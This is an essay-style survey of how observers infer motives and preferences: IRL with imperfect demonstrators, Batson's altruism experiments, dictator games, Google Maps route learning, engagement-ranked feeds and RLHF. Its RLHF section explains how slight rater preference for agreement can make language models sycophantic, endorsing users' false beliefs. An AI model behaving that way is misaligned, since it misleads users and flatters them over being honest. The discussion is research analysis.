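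Shah and colleagues were cautious about the better results. A neural network only approximates a planner, which reduced the reward it recovered. For the optimal demonstrator, an exact planning calculation recovered 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the network that learned from known rewards. The exact calculation also recovered more than the network for every biased demonstrator without random noise, even though it ignored their biases. With noise it could fail badly, recovering only 9% for the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator. All the demonstrators were simulated, and real people may have different biases in different tasks, which would break the assumption that one planner explains their behaviour in every task.

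### Imperfect demonstrators in 2026

In recent work, researchers mostly accept that the observer has to bring in outside assumptions, and they look for weak ones. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, limit how far mistakes can worsen a demonstrator's result, without modelling the mistakes themselves. Someone declares a number ε for each demonstrator, and the method keeps the reward functions under which that demonstrator's result is within ε of the best possible. Each new demonstrator can rule out more reward functions, because a reward function has to meet the limit for every demonstrator.

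Kim and colleagues tested their approach on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that served as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about only one portal, so none was close to optimal. To test an inferred reward function, they calculated how far the truly best behaviour fell short of optimal under that function. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. Under maximum-entropy IRL it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

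In a second test, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools, and the researchers trained a small language model to score answers. With all five demonstrators, the model scored a fully correct answer above a near miss 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than giving every answer the same score.

The declared limits are normative assumptions. They exclude the perverse shopkeeper, since someone who consistently works against his own aims falls very far short of the best result. A limit that is too strict can also exclude the true reward function. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. A reward function that scores everything equally meets every limit, so they also need behaviour they can assume is much worse than the demonstrators'. They then choose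 the reward function that most clearly separates this behaviour from the demonstrators'.

Someone may also make mistakes because she is still finding out what she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that her average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best just by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. But no method can reliably learn how much she prefers it, since she may end up watching nothing but thrillers.

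If a film viewer is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates of her own tastes become accurate, she will keep choosing comedies now and then, even if she prefers other genres. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows the total of her rewards can then recover each one from how often she chooses each genre. The extra information comes entirely from the assumption about how she makes mistakes. Someone who watches a comedy every Friday because her sister chooses the film could produce the same frequencies.

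*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who overlook part of a task. The robot learns from a person's initial demonstrations and then from further ones that target particular features. Its model allows her attention to each feature to differ between the two sets, but assumes that her reward function stays the same. This seems right for someone who forgot about a vase near the edge of the table until the robot drew her attention to it. But if the robot's question made her start caring about the vase, the model would treat her change of mind as the correction of an oversight.

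## Experiments that separate people's motives

The observer of the two shopkeepers had to wait for a tourist to come along, but a psychologist would hire someone to play one. In most experiments on motives, the researcher creates a situation in which two motives that usually lead to the same act lead to different acts, then counts how many people do each.

In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) explain the method with a story about two colleagues. One morning Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who is plain but well off. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert that weekend. At lunchtime she finds that her father has sent her two tickets, and on her way back she walks coolly past Frank to invite John. Either motive could explain her earlier attentiveness, but once she could get to the concert without Frank, the two would lead to different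 behaviour.

The investigator first lists the goals a person might have, then varies the circumstances so that the person can reach one without reaching the others. If Frank had never thought of the concert, he would have learned little from the tickets. He could also be wrong, since a colleague may have told Suzie something unpleasant about him over lunch. Experimenters deal with such accidents by assigning people to the two situations at random, which makes the accidents about equally common in both groups.

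### Watching Elaine

C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, spent decades using this method to study altruism. His *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that empathic concern produces an ultimate desire for another person's welfare. He defines empathic concern in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) as an emotion, such as sympathy, directed at someone in need. According to the most popular egoist rival, sympathetic people do help more, but they do it to get rid of their own distress.

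Experimenters can separate the wish to relieve one's own distress from the wish to help a victim by giving people an easy way to leave. Leaving can relieve their distress, but it does nothing for the victim. In Batson's first experiment of this kind, published in 1981, 44 female students watched what they thought was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks during a memory task. Elaine was actually an actress on videotape, and she reacted badly to the shocks. The experimenter then asked each observer whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

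To vary empathy, the researchers told some of the women that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own, and others that they were very different. To vary the ease of escape, they told half the women that they would watch only the first two of Elaine's ten trials, and the other half that they would watch all ten. Easy escape should reduce helping in both empathy groups if the women helped only to relieve their own distress, but only in the low-empathy group if empathy produces altruism.

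In a second experiment, 48 women took a harmless pill. Some believed that it caused uneasiness, so they attributed their uneasiness to the pill and saw their reaction to Elaine as mainly sympathy. Others believed that it caused a warm feeling, and saw their reaction as mainly distress. In a third experiment, published in 1982, researchers asked 84 women to help Carol, a student who had broken both legs, catch up on her classes. Half listened to her story while trying to imagine her feelings, and half while trying to stay objective. Escape was difficult if Carol would soon be back in the listener's class.

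| Participants | Helped when escape was easy | Helped when escape was difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |
| Felt mainly distress for Elaine | 33% | 75% |
| Felt mainly sympathy for Elaine | 83% | 58% |
| Listened to Carol objectively | 33% | 76% |
| Imagined Carol's feelings | 71% | 81% |

In all three experiments, an easy escape greatly reduced helping among the less empathic women but not among the others. By 1991, Batson and Shaw had counted more than half a dozen experiments with this design, all with the same pattern.

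The groups were small. The first experiment had only 11 women in each cell, so the 91% and 82% are ten women and nine. A rough 95% interval around the difference runs from 37 points in one direction to 19 in the other, so that experiment alone can't exclude a moderate effect of easy escape on the women who felt close to Elaine. The 58% is seven women out of twelve, against ten out of twelve in the neighbouring cell. Neither hypothesis predicts that sympathetic people will help less when they have to keep watching, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

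Another objection is that the women would still remember Elaine after leaving the room, so anyone who expected to think about her all evening had no escape. In 2009 Eric Stocks and colleagues therefore told some participants that they would soon receive training to delete their memory of a needy student's story, and told others that the training would strengthen it. Participants who felt little empathy helped less when they expected to forget. Those who felt a lot of empathy helped just as readily, although forgetting would have been an easy way to get the peace of mind that Lincoln said he wanted.

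### Fear of disapproval

Archer, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1981) proposed that empathy increases helping only when people expect others to judge them for failing to act on the concern they have expressed. Jim Fultz and colleagues, including Batson, tested this in 1986 in two studies that gave female students a chance to spend time with a lonely young woman. Some students believed that she and the experimenter would both know if they refused, and others believed that nobody would. In both studies, the more empathic students still helped more when a refusal would be secret.

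In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation or concern about social evaluation?*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated the experiment with 280 undergraduates, men as well as women, and registered their plan in advance. Privacy made no significant difference to how many hours the students volunteered, which counts against the theory that they volunteered for fear of disapproval. But asking them to imagine the stranger's feelings made no significant difference either. However, students who reported more empathy volunteered more hours. When the decision was private, each extra point on the empathy scale was associated with roughly a third more hours.

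The second result weakens the case for Batson's hypothesis because the hypothesis is about what empathy causes. If raising empathy doesn't raise helping, the two may be linked only because kind people both feel more sympathy and volunteer more. McCauley and colleagues call their replication partially successful, which seems fair. They did find that some people helped for show, since students who liked to display their moral character volunteered more only when others would know. Agreement with the principle that one should help people in need predicted volunteering mainly in private.

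McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, pooled experiments that told participants either to stay objective or to imagine another person's feelings. Telling people to stay objective reduced their empathic concern, but telling them to imagine the other person's feelings didn't significantly increase it. So the "high-empathy" participants in many of these experiments were probably reacting normally, while the instructions to stay objective had made the others less empathic than usual. This has little bearing on whether ordinary sympathy is altruistic, but it suggests that telling people to imagine someone's feelings may not make them more altruistic.

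### Guilt

People can feel guilty about refusing to help even if no one else finds out. To test whether people help in order to avoid this guilt, Batson's group gave some participants a good excuse to refuse. In one study, a pledge form showed that either five or two of the seven students asked earlier had agreed to help a young woman. Participants who felt little empathy helped less when most others had refused. Participants who felt a lot of empathy helped about as much in either case.

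In one version, volunteers who offered to take another student's shocks first had to pass a qualifying task. Some were told that most students pass it, and others that most fail. A person who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer for the hard task and then fail on purpose ("take a dive", as Batson and Shaw put it), because nobody blames her for failing a test that most people fail. Low-empathy volunteers did worse when told that most students fail, while high-empathy volunteers did better, as we would expect if they wanted to take the shocks and knew that passing would require more effort.

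If people automatically punish themselves for ignoring someone they feel sorry for, however good their reasons, the excuse provided by information about other students won't ease their guilt. Batson and Shaw admit this, but they think few people are so strict with themselves, and the low-empathy volunteers certainly weren't.

### Pride, shared joy and a better mood

People may also help in order to feel proud of it. Batson's group told participants that they could save someone from electric shocks, with no downside for themselves. Then, by apparent chance, some participants lost the opportunity, and for some the threat to the other person disappeared. Someone who wants to feel proud of helping should be disappointed to lose the opportunity. But the mood of high-empathy participants improved whenever the other person was safe, whether or not they had helped.

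Another experiment tried to detect what people were thinking about while they decided whether to help. People are slower to name the colour of the ink in which a word appears if the word relates to something on their minds. Participants heard about an orphaned student struggling to keep her younger brother and sister, then named the colours of words about her situation (such as LOSS and ADOPT), rewards (PROUD, PRAISE) and punishment (GUILT, SHAME). Among high-empathy participants, helping was correlated only with slowness on the words about her situation. The experiment usefully tests two egoist explanations at once, that people help to gain rewards and that they help to avoid punishment. But what is on someone's mind needn't be what she ultimately wants, as when a shopkeeper counting out change thinks about coins.

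Kyle Smith and colleagues proposed a subtler theory in 1989, that we help people in order to share their joy at being rescued. The evidence above doesn't count against this theory, because it doesn't matter under the theory who does the rescuing. Smith's group compared people who expected news of the victim's progress with people who didn't. Overall, empathic people helped more whether or not they expected news. Smith and colleagues set this result aside because a check suggested that they had failed to vary empathy properly. When they regrouped the participants by the feelings they reported, empathy increased helping only if participants expected news.

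*Evidence for Altruism* disputes that way of measuring empathy, and *Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* (1991), by Batson and colleagues, describes three experiments. In two of them, participants could choose between a second interview with a person in need and an interview with somebody else. They were told that the person had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of being much better by then, supposedly according to experts. People hoping for joy at the person's improvement should have chosen the second interview more often as the chance rose. The high-empathy participants chose it more often than the others did, but no more often at 80% than the theory of simple concern would predict. If anything, it was the low-empathy participants who chose it more often when the chance of improvement was higher.

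The dispute about mood was harder to settle. In 1987 Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that seeing someone suffer makes empathic people sad, and that they help because helping cheers them up. They gave some participants a placebo and said it would keep their mood from changing for a while, so that they wouldn't expect helping to improve it. Those participants helped less. Batson's side replied that the procedure had also distracted people from the victim. A cleaner test is to promise participants something cheering whether or not they help. Mark Schaller and Cialdini tried this in 1988 and claimed support for their theory, but admitted that the support was weak. Batson's group tried it twice and found that empathic people still helped. Batson and Shaw conclude that the mood theory is probably wrong, but acknowledge that they may be mistaken.

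### Oneness

In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues offered a different explanation, that helping people we feel close to is partly a way of helping ourselves because we see part of ourselves in them. Participants imagined a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble, and said how much they would help. They also chose which pair of overlapping circles best represented their relationship with that person. After the researchers controlled for this sense of oneness, empathic concern no longer predicted substantial help.

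Participants in those studies only imagined helping. Batson's group replied in the same year with experiments in which participants could volunteer real time, and found that a sense of merging with the other person did not explain the effect of empathy. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues likewise found in a large preregistered online experiment that empathic concern predicted the quality of the supportive messages people wrote to someone in distress, but a sense of overlap did not.

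It is also unclear why oneness would be egoistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody literally believes he exists in two bodies, and that if people did blur the boundary between themselves and others, they should also be confused about whom to help. A father who couldn't tell his son's hunger from his own would have no particular reason to feed his son rather than himself.

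### The next egoist hypothesis

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Batson's experiments "very bad news for psychological egoism". It also describes how an egoist could still explain the results, by supposing that people believe only helping will stop their pain or guilt. They would then not take an easier way out, because they wouldn't expect it to bring relief. This belief resembles the fixed illusion that Stich thought evolution might have given parents. The encyclopedia suggests testing whether people have the belief, which is reasonable if it is an ordinary one, but it is hard to see how to test for a belief that evidence can't change and people can't report.

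Batson's experiments mostly removed one selfish reason for helping at a time. Suppose a sympathetic person wants to escape her distress, avoid guilt and be well thought of, and any one of these is enough to make her help. If she can walk away from the distress, she still helps to avoid guilt, and if she has an excuse not to help, she still helps to escape the distress. She would produce Batson's results in every experiment without having any altruistic desire. To rule her out, an experimenter would have to remove all the selfish reasons together.

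The theory that people help for several selfish motives has to explain why the extra motives appear only in people who feel sympathy, since people who felt little sympathy left when they could. Parents may well teach children to feel guilty about ignoring someone they pity, so the theory isn't absurd. But egoism was attractive because it was simple, and it is no longer simple if it needs several hidden motives, each taking over when an experimenter blocks another. An observer who began with even odds should now think altruism considerably more likely, mainly because it predicted these results, while the egoist theories had to be revised afterwards.

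### Leaving quietly

Economists have studied generosity with the *dictator game*, in which one person divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say. Many people give something, which looks like concern for the stranger. In 2006 Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes let each dictator, after deciding how to divide $10, take $9 instead and leave. The stranger would then get nothing and never hear about the game.

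In the first study, 11 of 40 dictators took the $9 exit, which nobody should do if they care only about how much money each person ends up with. A selfish dictator would do better to keep all $10, and a generous one could keep $9 and give the stranger $1. In a second study, 9 of 21 left in the ordinary game, but only 1 of 24 left when the stranger would never learn where any money came from. The people who left seem to have been willing to pay a dollar to avoid disappointing someone or being thought badly of.

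Stefano DellaVigna, John List and Ulrike Malmendier (2012) studied door-to-door fundraising near Chicago. A flyer announcing the time of the visit reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. When the flyer included a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28% to 42%. Most of the loss was in gifts below $10, which suggests that social pressure explains small donations much better than larger ones.

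These results look different from Batson's, where an easy escape made no difference to whether sympathetic people helped. But the dictators had heard no sad story, so they had no particular reason to feel sympathy. They were more like the women who thought they had nothing in common with Elaine.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let people avoid learning how their choice would affect the other person, rather than letting them leave the game. In the basic game, the dictator chooses between A, which pays her $6 and the other person $1, and B, which pays them $5 each. Of 19 dictators, 14 (74%) chose B, the fair option.

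In the other version, a coin toss had already determined whether the other person's payments were the same as before or swapped. The dictator could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost.

| Other person's payments | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| As in the basic game | Dictator 6, other 1 | Dictator 5, other 5 |
| Reversed | Dictator 6, other 5 | Dictator 5, other 1 |

Suppose a dictator values each dollar for the other person at w times a dollar for herself. In the basic game, B is worth 5 + 5w to her and A is worth 6 + w, so she chooses B if w is above ¼. In the version with the button, choosing A without looking is worth 6 + 3w on average. Looking, and then picking whichever option gives the other person $5, is worth 5.5 + 5w on average. Looking is better if w is above ¼, the same condition as in the basic game. So anyone who cares enough about the other person to choose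 B in the basic game should click the button in the other version.

Of the dictators with a button, 44% didn't press it, and where the payments were the same as in the basic game, only 6 of 16 (38%) chose B. No fixed value of w explains the fall from 74% to 38%. Dana and colleagues called the opportunity that these people took "moral wiggle room". If the 38% would also have been fair in the basic game, then about half of the people who chose fairly there would have behaved differently with a button they could ignore, and their choices in the basic game don't show which of them would have done so.

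The groups had only 19 and 16 people, so the result needed repeating. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, which makes it unlikely that the dictators were worrying about the experimenter's opinion. Zachary Grossman later showed that ignorance is much less common when people have to choose it actively, so some of the dictators probably stayed ignorant only because it required no action. Linh Vu and colleagues then combined 22 studies with more than 6,000 participants, in what Big Think describes as the first meta-analysis of wilful ignorance. When given the choice, about 40% of people avoided the information, and generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

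Not all of the 40% who didn't click are hypocrites, because a thoroughly selfish person would have taken the $6 anyway and has no use for the information. The 15.6-point fall in generous choices is a better measure of how many people are generous only when they can't avoid knowing what their choice does.

### Giving that does the recipient no good

Someone who donates $10 may want the charity to have the money or may want the satisfaction of giving, which economists call *warm glow*, after James Andreoni's work around 1990. Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman (2008) designed an experiment to isolate warm glow. Each participant had $10 and could give some of it to a charity of their choice, but the experimenters reduced their own gift to that charity by the same amount, so it received $10 whatever the participant did. About 57% of participants still gave something, and the average gift was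 20% of their money.

This is hard to explain by concern for the charity, unless the participants misunderstood the rules. They may have given for pleasure, but they may also have thought it their duty to contribute, or felt sorry for the experimenters, whose money they were saving.

Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie (2017) measured how much warm glow matters when gifts do some good. Participants could add to a foundation's gift to a child whose home had burned down. Suppose the foundation gives $6 more and the participant has $6 less to spend. If she gives $6 less, she and the child both end up with exactly what they had before. Someone who cares only about what the child receives and what she keeps will do that. Someone who enjoys giving will cut her gift by less than $6, because part of what she wanted was to give the money herself.

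When the foundation gave little, people cut their own gifts by almost a dollar for each extra dollar it gave. When it gave a lot, they cut them by less. Warm glow should be more visible in that case, because the child's need is less urgent. The researchers concluded that warm glow was real but weak, and that concern for the child explained most of the giving. This is compatible with Crumpler and Grossman's result, because their experiment removed every other reason to give. The giving that remained had to come from something like warm glow, even if warm glow plays only a small part in ordinary donations.

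### How people read goals

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how people infer each other's aims by watching. Participants watched an animated dot move around a simple maze with three marked places. The wall in its way was sometimes solid and sometimes had a gap. The animation stopped at various points, and participants rated how likely the dot was to be heading for each place.

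The researchers compared these ratings with several versions of a Bayesian observer who assumes that the dot is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it usually takes short routes but occasionally errs. In one version, the observer assumes that the dot's goal never changes, and in another, that it may change along the way. For example, suppose there are two possible goals, one to the left and one to the right, and each step is 7.4 times as likely if it leads towards the dot's goal as if it leads away. The dot takes three steps left and then one step right. If the goal is fixed, the step right cancels one of the steps left, and the odds are 55 to 1 that the goal is on the left. If there is a 25% chance before each new step that the dot picks its goal afresh, the odds are close to even, because the older steps may belong to an earlier goal.

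People reasoned much more like the second observer, which allowed for changes of goal. Its judgements had a correlation of 0.97 with the participants' average ratings, compared with 0.82 for the observer that assumed a fixed goal. But a crude rule that used only the dot's latest move did about as well as the second observer. Baker and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which people watched more of the path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier moment. This time the correlation was 0.95 for the second observer and 0.83 for the crude rule.

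These are correlations with averages, which smooth out disagreement between participants. They also measure how closely people's reasoning resembles the model's, not whether people inferred the dot's motives correctly, since it had none. The task was also easier than Frank's in that the three possible goals were marked on the screen, whereas Frank had to think of the concert himself.

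## How deployed systems infer what people want

The people watching the dot had to guess its goal, but someone who asks Google Maps for directions types in her destination. The system still has to infer how she would like to get there, such as whether she would drive five minutes longer to avoid a steep hill. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred such preferences from the routes people drove. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL.

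### The Google Maps route model

The researchers treated the road network as a Markov decision process with about 200 million states, most of them stretches of road. The actions are turns, and a trip ends at the destination. The data came from two weeks of trips by people who had navigation running. After removing trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths, the researchers trained the model on 110 million routes and checked it on another 10 million.

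The reward for a stretch of road has two parts. A neural network computes the first from features such as predicted travel time, surface and speed limit. The second is a separate number for each stretch, and these numbers make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters. The same rewards work for every destination, whereas a copied policy would have to specify a turn for every combination of location and destination.

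Barnes and colleagues report that their model improved route accuracy by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, relative to a system that picks the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. A suggested route counts as correct only if it matches the driven route exactly, so a detour of one block counts as a failure. For cars worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. Exact matches don't measure whether drivers were happy with their routes. People with navigation running also tend to follow its directions, so some of the matches presumably reflect Google's earlier suggestions.

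Much of the improvement came from local detail. In nine test cities, the old system matched 42.7% of car routes. Rewards based on a simple formula raised this to 45.5%, and adding a separate reward value for each stretch of road raised it to 49.3%. For example, the map wrongly marks a road in Nottingham as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers kept using the road, so the model gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This corrected for the map's error and improved the directions, but it made the reward function a worse description of what drivers want.

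Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, warn that a flexible reward function can absorb many things besides preferences, including congestion and routes that weren't really available. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge because it is always jammed, and the model learns a low reward for the bridge. If a toll then clears the jam, the model will wrongly predict that drivers still avoid it. Tran and colleagues reviewed research on route choice and found only limited evidence about how learned models perform after real interventions or on a different road network.

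More than one reward function can fit the same behaviour, but this matters little for giving directions. The driver states her destination, the map shows where nearly every turn leads, and millions of people make similar choices every day. A bad suggestion usually delays her by only a few minutes, and she can ignore it. The system also mostly predicts behaviour on the same roads where it learned, so any reward function that fits will do.

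### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media platforms mostly rank posts by *engagement*, which means how likely the user is to click, like, reply or keep watching. Users don't state what they want from the feed, so the platforms treat these acts as revealed preferences, much as economists treated purchases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that inferring what users want from their behaviour can go wrong even if a platform aims only to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

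In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p, which they call the content's *moreishness*, and the user then carries on without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The expected length of a session and its value to the considered self are

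items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the time until the user has had enough. The second covers her scrolling after that, which gives her nothing and lowers the total value by W per item. If she expects the total to be negative, she doesn't open the app. The table shows four feeds with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per session | Value to the considered self |
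|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her considered interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 (using it would be worth −4) |

The second and third feeds both double the length of a session, so a platform that measures only session length can't tell which change helped the user. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits.

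Moreish content isn't always bad for users. If more gripping posts are also more worthwhile, engagement and value rise together up to a point. The model assumes that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. This assumption is normative because the same behaviour would fit a user who truly wanted to scroll all evening and felt guilty only out of habit.

### What users say about their feeds

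*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared engagement with what people said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the site's algorithm had picked for each user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

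The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, by 0.24. Users liked the algorithm's selections slightly more overall (0.06 standard deviations) but liked its political selections less (−0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted. It was a slightly better guide overall, and the audit doesn't show that engagement is useless as evidence. The participants were at best roughly representative of Twitter users, since they came from a site for paid online work and were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

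Milli and colleagues then ranked about twenty tweets for each user by that user's own answers. The top ten contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's ten, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from fewer tweets attacking the user's own side.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in late 2024. They asked the users about their values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values in posts the algorithm promoted.

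Replies may be part of the reason. The posts that people liked or reposted matched their stated values fairly well, but the posts they replied to hardly did, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to a post because they object to it. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like, so users who argue with posts may be shown more posts they object to. Epstein and colleagues say this explanation still needs a causal test. Their evidence about replies is limited because replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement they recorded.

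### Surveys inside the feed

Some platforms now ask users directly what they want. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asks how well a video matches the viewer's interests. The company's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3%, so when they predicted a match, the viewer agreed less than half the time. Meta then trained a small model to predict the survey answers from its main system's predictions about likes, watching and other behaviour. Precision rose to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings became 5.4% more common and engagement rose by 5.2%.

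This method uses behaviour as evidence of what people want, without assuming that they want whatever they engage with. The survey answers serve the same purpose as the known rewards that Shah and colleagues' network used to learn how its demonstrators planned. The method works only if the people who answer the surveys are like those who don't. Meta adjusts for differences between them, but only for those it has measured.

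Survey answers are also scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that appears on about 0.5% of video views. Fewer than 2% of those surveys get a click, so there is less than one answer for every 10,000 views. The survey appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so people who swipe away at once never see it.

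Li and colleagues checked the answers against behaviour and found that satisfied viewers engaged with the video more than usual, and dissatisfied viewers less. This suggests that people weren't answering at random. But the questions were meant to find cases where engagement and satisfaction differ, and an average correlation can't show whether the answers are right in those cases.

People can also say yes to everything in a survey without giving anything up. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) addressed this by giving young adults a limited number of coins to divide among types of content. The study counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news in a mock feed but gave that category one coin or none.

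### Ratings used to train language models

Developers of language models also ask people what they prefer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a rater reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The usual assumption is that raters are Boltzmann-rational, so the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ is

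P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y)))

where r is the score. Each rating records only that one person, following particular instructions, preferred one response to another. It doesn't record whether she chose it because it was accurate or because it agreed with her.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that even a slight preference for agreement among raters can make a model much more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters prefer a response that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time. The agreeing response then scores higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In an idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βr) and rescales the results to sum to 1, where r is the response's score and β measures how hard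 the developers optimize. If the original model agreed 20% of the time, the trained model agrees 23% of the time with β = 1, 41% with β = 5 and 65% with β = 10. The effect is small if the original model almost always corrects the user, because there is little agreement to amplify.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much raters favour agreement. They used a language model to grade how much each response in three public sets of ratings agreed with the user.

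| Ratings | Who chose | Preferred response more agreeable | Preferred response less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users comparing two models | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points |

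The gap was often largest when the user was right. For mistaken moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the result depends on who does the rating and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' general taste for flattery is too simple an explanation of sycophancy. That seems right, but even a small gap is a concern if training amplifies it. They also point out that if users are mostly right, a reward model could learn to reward agreement for its own sake.

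Giving a trained model information about the user can increase inappropriate agreement. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user just before her question raised the rate by about 7 percentage points.

Pooling the ratings can also hide disagreement. Suppose people are rating responses to the draft of a novel, and 60% of them always prefer frank criticism while 40% always prefer encouragement. The reward model scores criticism 0.4 higher, as it would if every rater mildly preferred criticism and chose it 60% of the time. With β = 10, a model that initially gave each response half the time would end up criticizing 98% of the time. That might suit raters who all had the same mild preference, but here it would nearly always give 40% of them the wrong response. Developers could distinguish the two cases by asking the same raters again, since raters with fixed preferences would repeat their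 answers and those with mild preferences often wouldn't.

### Keeping the objective uncertain

A system could instead treat the 60% as its uncertainty about what a particular novelist wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built cooperative inverse reinforcement learning on this idea. It is a game in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates them as it watches the person act.

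Because the robot and the person share a reward, the robot benefits from learning what the person wants, and the person benefits from teaching it. The person may therefore act differently than they would alone. For example, a shop owner training a stand-in might serve a tourist before her regulars to show that tourists get correct change too.

Suppose the right response to the novelist is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If there is a 60% chance that she wants criticism, criticizing has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the system asks which she wants and she answers truthfully, the value is 0.9, because bothering her subtracts 0.1. Asking is better unless one response has more than a 95% chance of being right. The system should also stop if she objects halfway through, because her objection is evidence that it has misunderstood her.

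However, the calculation depends on the system's prior. If the system starts out 99% sure that novelists want criticism, it expects 0.98 from criticizing and never asks, even if its confidence is misplaced. The novelist may also want something the system hasn't considered, such as a check for spelling mistakes. If the system gives that wish a probability of zero, Bayes' rule will keep the probability at zero whatever she says.

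The system also needs a model of how people answer questions. Some novelists say "be honest" when they are hoping for praise. Suppose novelists who want criticism always say it, and those who want praise say it half the time. If the odds that a novelist wants criticism start at 3:2, her request for honesty raises them only to 3:1. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the system can't learn the half-the-time rate from her answers alone, because answers are also behaviour.

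Asking people what they want still requires assumptions about them, but these can be more plausible than the ones needed to infer it from their behaviour. For example, it is easier to believe that most novelists who ask for criticism want it than that people want to see more of every post they argue with.

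## Experiments and incident inquiries on AI agents

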